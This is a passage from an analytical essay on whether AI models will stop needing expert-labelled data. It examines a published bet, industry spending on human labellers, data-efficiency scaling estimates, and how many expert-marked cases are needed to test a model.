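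The bettors agreed to draw 60 papers at random each year from each of three conferences: AAAI, NeurIPS and The Web Conference. One person from each side would look at each paper and answer whether it used human-labelled data to train or evaluate a model. The column's editors would rule on disagreements and throw out papers on which the two sides still couldn't agree. Schaekermann and Homan would win only if the fall passed a one-sided statistical test at the 5% level. With all 180 papers counted in both years, that means

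$$z=\frac{p_{2020}-p_{2025}}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)/180}}>1.645$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two proportions. Suppose 108 of the 180 papers used human labels in 2020. Schaekermann and Homan would then need 92 or fewer in 2025, a drop of nearly nine percentage points. If the true share had fallen by five points, they would have had only about one chance in four of winning. Aroyo and Paritosh argued that reliance on labels would increase, but they would also win if it stayed the same or fell slightly.

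AAAI, the association that publishes the magazine, lists the bet on the column's page without a result, and nobody seems to have announced one.

The result would be weak evidence about the forecast in any case. A paper that used ten labels counts the same as one that used ten million, and a paper that reuses an old dataset counts in full even though no expert did new work for it. The bet also counts expert data used only for evaluation, so if a model taught itself a task and researchers then tested it on 500 expert answers, the paper would count in favour of Aroyo and Paritosh, although the model learned the way the forecast predicted. A sample of conference papers also mostly misses the companies that buy expert labels in bulk.

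### What AI companies spend on experts

Nobody has good statistics on that spending. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, gives rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for the year, the vast majority of it from about five companies.

Mercor, a fast-growing supplier of training material, hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce and grade it. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and 91% of that came from companies that build large general-purpose models. Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology outlet that summarised the same report, adds that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. At $100 an hour, that share of the first-half revenue would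 pay for about four million hours of work, or roughly 4,000 people working full-time for six months.

Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training at its latest monthly rate, up from $550 million. The evidence is weaker for Surge AI, another large supplier. The description of a podcast episode with one of its employees, The Neuron's *Inside the Secret Labs Where AI Learns to Work* (2026), gives revenue of $1.2 billion but not the year. Scale AI and Turing don't seem to have reliable public figures for 2026.

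In 2024, however, OpenAI's internal projections showed its data costs falling, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives what appear to be the same projections, with costs starting at $500 million a year and shrinking to $200 million towards the end of the decade. If five companies spent $8 billion of the estimated $10 billion in 2025, they averaged $1.6 billion each. OpenAI's own spending could differ from that average, but a fall in its costs looks unlikely.

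### Why spending can rise while need falls

Spending is the number of tasks multiplied by the labels per task and the price of each label. Rising spending therefore doesn't show that each task needs as many labels as before. In this invented example, a company's spending grows from $20 million to $250 million in two different ways:

| | Tasks taught | Labels per task | Price per label | Spending |
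|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 200 | $100 | $20 million |
| Later, if models learn no faster | 12,500 | 200 | $100 | $250 million |
| Later, if models learn faster | 10,000 | 50 | $500 | $250 million |

In the last row, each task needs a quarter as many labels, but the company teaches ten times as many tasks, and each label takes an expert five hours instead of one because the tasks are harder. Mercor's revenue is consistent with either explanation.

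Even the number of labels per task could mislead researchers who took it from companies' orders. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and suppliers of practice environments for an Epoch AI newsletter. One interviewee said that a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones. Another thought that demand for mathematics tasks might already be shrinking, while suppliers expected rapid growth in office work such as filing expense reports. If a task needed 200 labels last year and needs none this year, it disappears from the orders, and a harder task that needs 200 takes its place. The average order could therefore stay at 200 labels per task for years while the number needed for any particular task fell to zero.

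Companies may also buy labels that their models could manage without, because computing is so expensive that a good task is worth buying even if it only shortens the training. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and they cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. A developer that saves a little by buying a worse task could waste all of that computing. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year, whereas OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026.

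The spending does count against one version of the forecast, that expert labels were already unnecessary by 2026. Companies would hardly have spent billions of dollars on labels if they could have built the same models without them. To find out whether the need is falling, researchers would have to count how many labels each new model needs to reach the same score on the same task.

### How large a model would need only ten examples

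Without that series, the best available guide is the effect of model size. Let $D$ be the number of examples needed to reach a fixed standard on one task. If it falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, then

$$D(N)=D_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-s}$$

where a model with $N_0$ parameters needs $D_0$ examples. Solving for size gives

$$\frac{N}{N_0}=\left(\frac{D_0}{D}\right)^{1/s}$$

Cutting the number of examples from 1,000 to 10 is a 100-fold reduction, so the model has to be $100^{1/s}$ times larger. Values of $s$ come from the fine-tuning experiments already described. Where a study fitted separate exponents $a$ for size and $b$ for data, $s$ is $a/b$.

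| Source of the exponent | $s$ | Increase in size needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (a low value, for comparison) | 0.5 | 10,000 times |
| Kirstain and colleagues, most tasks | 1.05 | 80 times |
| Hernandez and colleagues, Python | 2.1 | 9 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, English–Chinese | 2.4 | 7 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, English–German | 3.5 | 4 times |

Kirstain and colleagues' figure is the most relevant, because they used 32 to 2,048 examples and the other experiments used far more. But it comes from a single comparison, in which a model with 800 million parameters needed about four times as many examples as one with 3 billion. If the true ratio was three, the required increase in model size would rise from 80 times to about 250, and if it was five, the increase would fall to 44 times.

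Making a trillion-parameter model 80 times larger would give it 80 trillion parameters, about half of Knoche's estimate of the number of synapses in the brain. If the developer also increased the training text in proportion, training would take 6,400 times as much computing. That is a lot of computing to save 990 labels on one task, although the same model would need fewer labels on every other task too.

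Extrapolating from a 3-billion-parameter model to one with 80 trillion is very uncertain, and the result depends as much on the task as on the exponent. Suppose five of the 1,000 examples teach preferences that a judge has never written down. A larger model would still need those five, so to get by with ten in total it would have to cut the other 995 to five, which takes a model about 160 times larger. If ten or more of the examples are like that, no model could need fewer than ten, however large it is.

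Better training could achieve the same reduction without a larger model. If data efficiency improved by 30% a year, Byrnes's rough figure for learning algorithms, going from 1,000 examples to 10 would take about 18 years. If it doubled every year, that would take less than seven. A new kind of learning algorithm might do it all at once, but nobody could predict when from a fitted trend.

### Why the power law never reaches zero

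$N^{-s}$ stays above zero however large $N$ becomes. At Kirstain and colleagues' rate, going from ten examples to one takes another ninefold increase in model size, and so does going from one to a tenth. A single task can't need a tenth of an example, but a tenth could be the average over many tasks. If nine out of ten tasks needed no examples and the other needed one, the average would be 0.1, and the forecast would be true for most tasks.

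The power law is also the wrong formula for small numbers of examples, because it has no place for what a model can do with none. A better one for this purpose starts from the model's score without examples. Je and Raffel's median scores, converted to log odds, are close to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+0.44\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n}{11}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $a$ is the log odds with none. This curve is within about three percentage points of the measured median at every dataset size. If $t$ is the log odds of the required score, the number of examples needed is

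$$n=11\left(e^{(t-a)/0.44}-1\right)$$

This reaches zero as soon as $a$ reaches $t$. If the required score is 90% and the rest of the curve stays the same, the numbers are:

| Score without examples | 49% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to reach 90% | 1,800 | 630 | 230 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

So models could stop needing labelled examples for a task without learning any faster, as long as newer models start from higher scores. Starting scores have been rising on many benchmarks, though partly because developers prepare their models for those benchmarks.

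The curve describes the median of 30 tasks, and a single task can differ greatly from it. On BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, the model started at 85% and needed thousands of examples to get close to 90%, whereas the table's estimate is 20. The last few errors on a task are often the hardest to remove, and some may come from wrong or disputed answers in the test.

### Saying what is wanted

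Even a perfect learner would need someone to tell it what it can't work out. Suppose a judge has 20 unwritten preferences, each a choice between two equally likely options. A newcomer who guesses, however clever, will get about ten right. Learning all 20 takes at least 20 bits of information from someone who knows the judge.

That can take very little work. A clerk could list all 20 on one page, and a model that follows instructions well could apply them at once, while one that learns slowly might need hundreds of corrected drafts. Faster learning can therefore replace hundreds of labels with one page. That page still counts as an expert label if the clerk writes it for the model, but not if it already exists for new employees.

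Companies have many rules of this kind. According to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), Adarsh Hiremath, one of Mercor's chief executives, argues that a model with high scores on public tests may do badly with one company's own software, rules and unusual cases. Hiremath has an interest in saying so because Mercor sells the remedy, but Patel made much the same point about the biologist's slides.

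Contested conventions are harder, because no single expert has the answer. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, points out that regions differ in how much violent content they tolerate. In Liu's example, four of six reviewers call a comment toxic, and Liu suggests training the model to say that the comment is 67% likely to be toxic. But with six reviewers, the margin of error is roughly 38 points either way. Reducing it to five points would take about 340 reviewers for that one comment.

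A model could predict such opinions, perhaps well, from what people have already written, and could apply a written policy without asking reviewers. But somebody has to decide whose opinion counts and write the policy, and the old text will be out of date when views change. Aroyo and Paritosh's argument about subjective judgements is strongest here, and it doesn't depend on models being slow learners.

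### Checking the result

Someone also has to find out whether the model does the job well enough. If its true accuracy is $p$ and an expert marks $n$ randomly chosen cases, the measured accuracy typically misses $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that distance on each side. To get a margin of $e$, the expert therefore has to mark

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

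cases. For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of two points,

$$n=\frac{3.84\times0.95\times0.05}{0.02^2}\approx456$$

The formula does not depend on how the learner reached 95%, so it gives the same number for a model trained on a million examples, a model trained on none, and a new paralegal.

| Accuracy | Margin of error | Cases to mark |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 points | 73 |
| 95% | 2 points | 456 |
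| 95% | 1 point | 1,825 |
| 99% | 1 point | 380 |

At ten minutes a case and $100 an hour, marking 456 cases takes 76 hours and costs $7,600. At 30 seconds a dot, a biologist could mark 456 dots in less than four hours. But a law firm that files only 100 motions a year in one court would, even allowing for the small total, have to check 82 of them to know the model's accuracy that year to within two points, so it might as well check all 100.

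Experts also make mistakes. If they mark 3% of cases wrongly, even a perfect model will appear to be 97% accurate. Having three experts mark each case reduces these errors but raises the number of judgements from 456 to 1,368.

Some checks need fewer marked cases. A company that only wants to be confident that accuracy is above 95% can mark 59 cases and accept the model if all of them are right, since a model with exactly 95% accuracy would pass less than 5% of the time. This works only if the model is much better than 95%, because one with 98% accuracy would still fail about 70% of the time. A company can also use an automatic grader on a large number of cases and have experts mark a smaller sample to correct its errors. If the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' is 0.8, the variance of the accuracy estimate falls by 64%, and about 164 expert marks give the same precision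 as 456 without the grader.

Employers don't measure a new paralegal's accuracy to within two points. A supervisor reads the first few filings closely and later only glances at them, partly because a paralegal who is unsure will usually ask. Companies might supervise models the same way if models became as good at recognising when a task was beyond their ability. The 456 cases are therefore needed only for tasks that require such a precise measurement.

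### Which forecast fits the evidence

The forecast counts expert testing only if the developer trains on the results, so testing could continue forever without making the forecast false. As models need fewer training examples, a larger share of labels would be for testing. If a task needs 456 test cases, they make up about a third of the labels when there are 1,000 training examples, 70% when there are 200, and 98% when there are 10.

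Training still dominates the part of the market that Barber and Denain describe. An employee of one supplier told them that customers wanted environments for reinforcement learning perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as benchmarks. Mercor expects this to change. According to Riley, it builds each corporate customer a benchmark based on the customer's own standards, which is then the starting point for further training of the model. Zhidongxi reports that Mercor's projections for investors show AI developers' share of its revenue falling from 91% to less than a third by 2030, though benchmarks would be only part of what the new customers bought.

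If a developer trains a model on the cases meant for testing it, experts have to mark new ones for an honest test.

The best-supported claim is that new tasks will need fewer labels than they do now. In most of the fine-tuning experiments, larger models needed fewer examples, and rising spending is compatible with that. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown the number of examples falling from one generation of commercial models to the next on tasks new to all of them.

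It is also likely that people will eventually use most labels to test models rather than train them, at least for tasks where mistakes are serious enough to justify several hundred test cases. This will happen once a task needs fewer training examples than test cases, but the market evidence suggests that it hasn't happened yet.

The forecast that no expert will need to label training data is plausible for tasks whose rules are already documented, or where the model can see the results of its own actions, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. For tasks that depend on private or disputed preferences, the forecast is probably false unless somebody has already written them down for another purpose.
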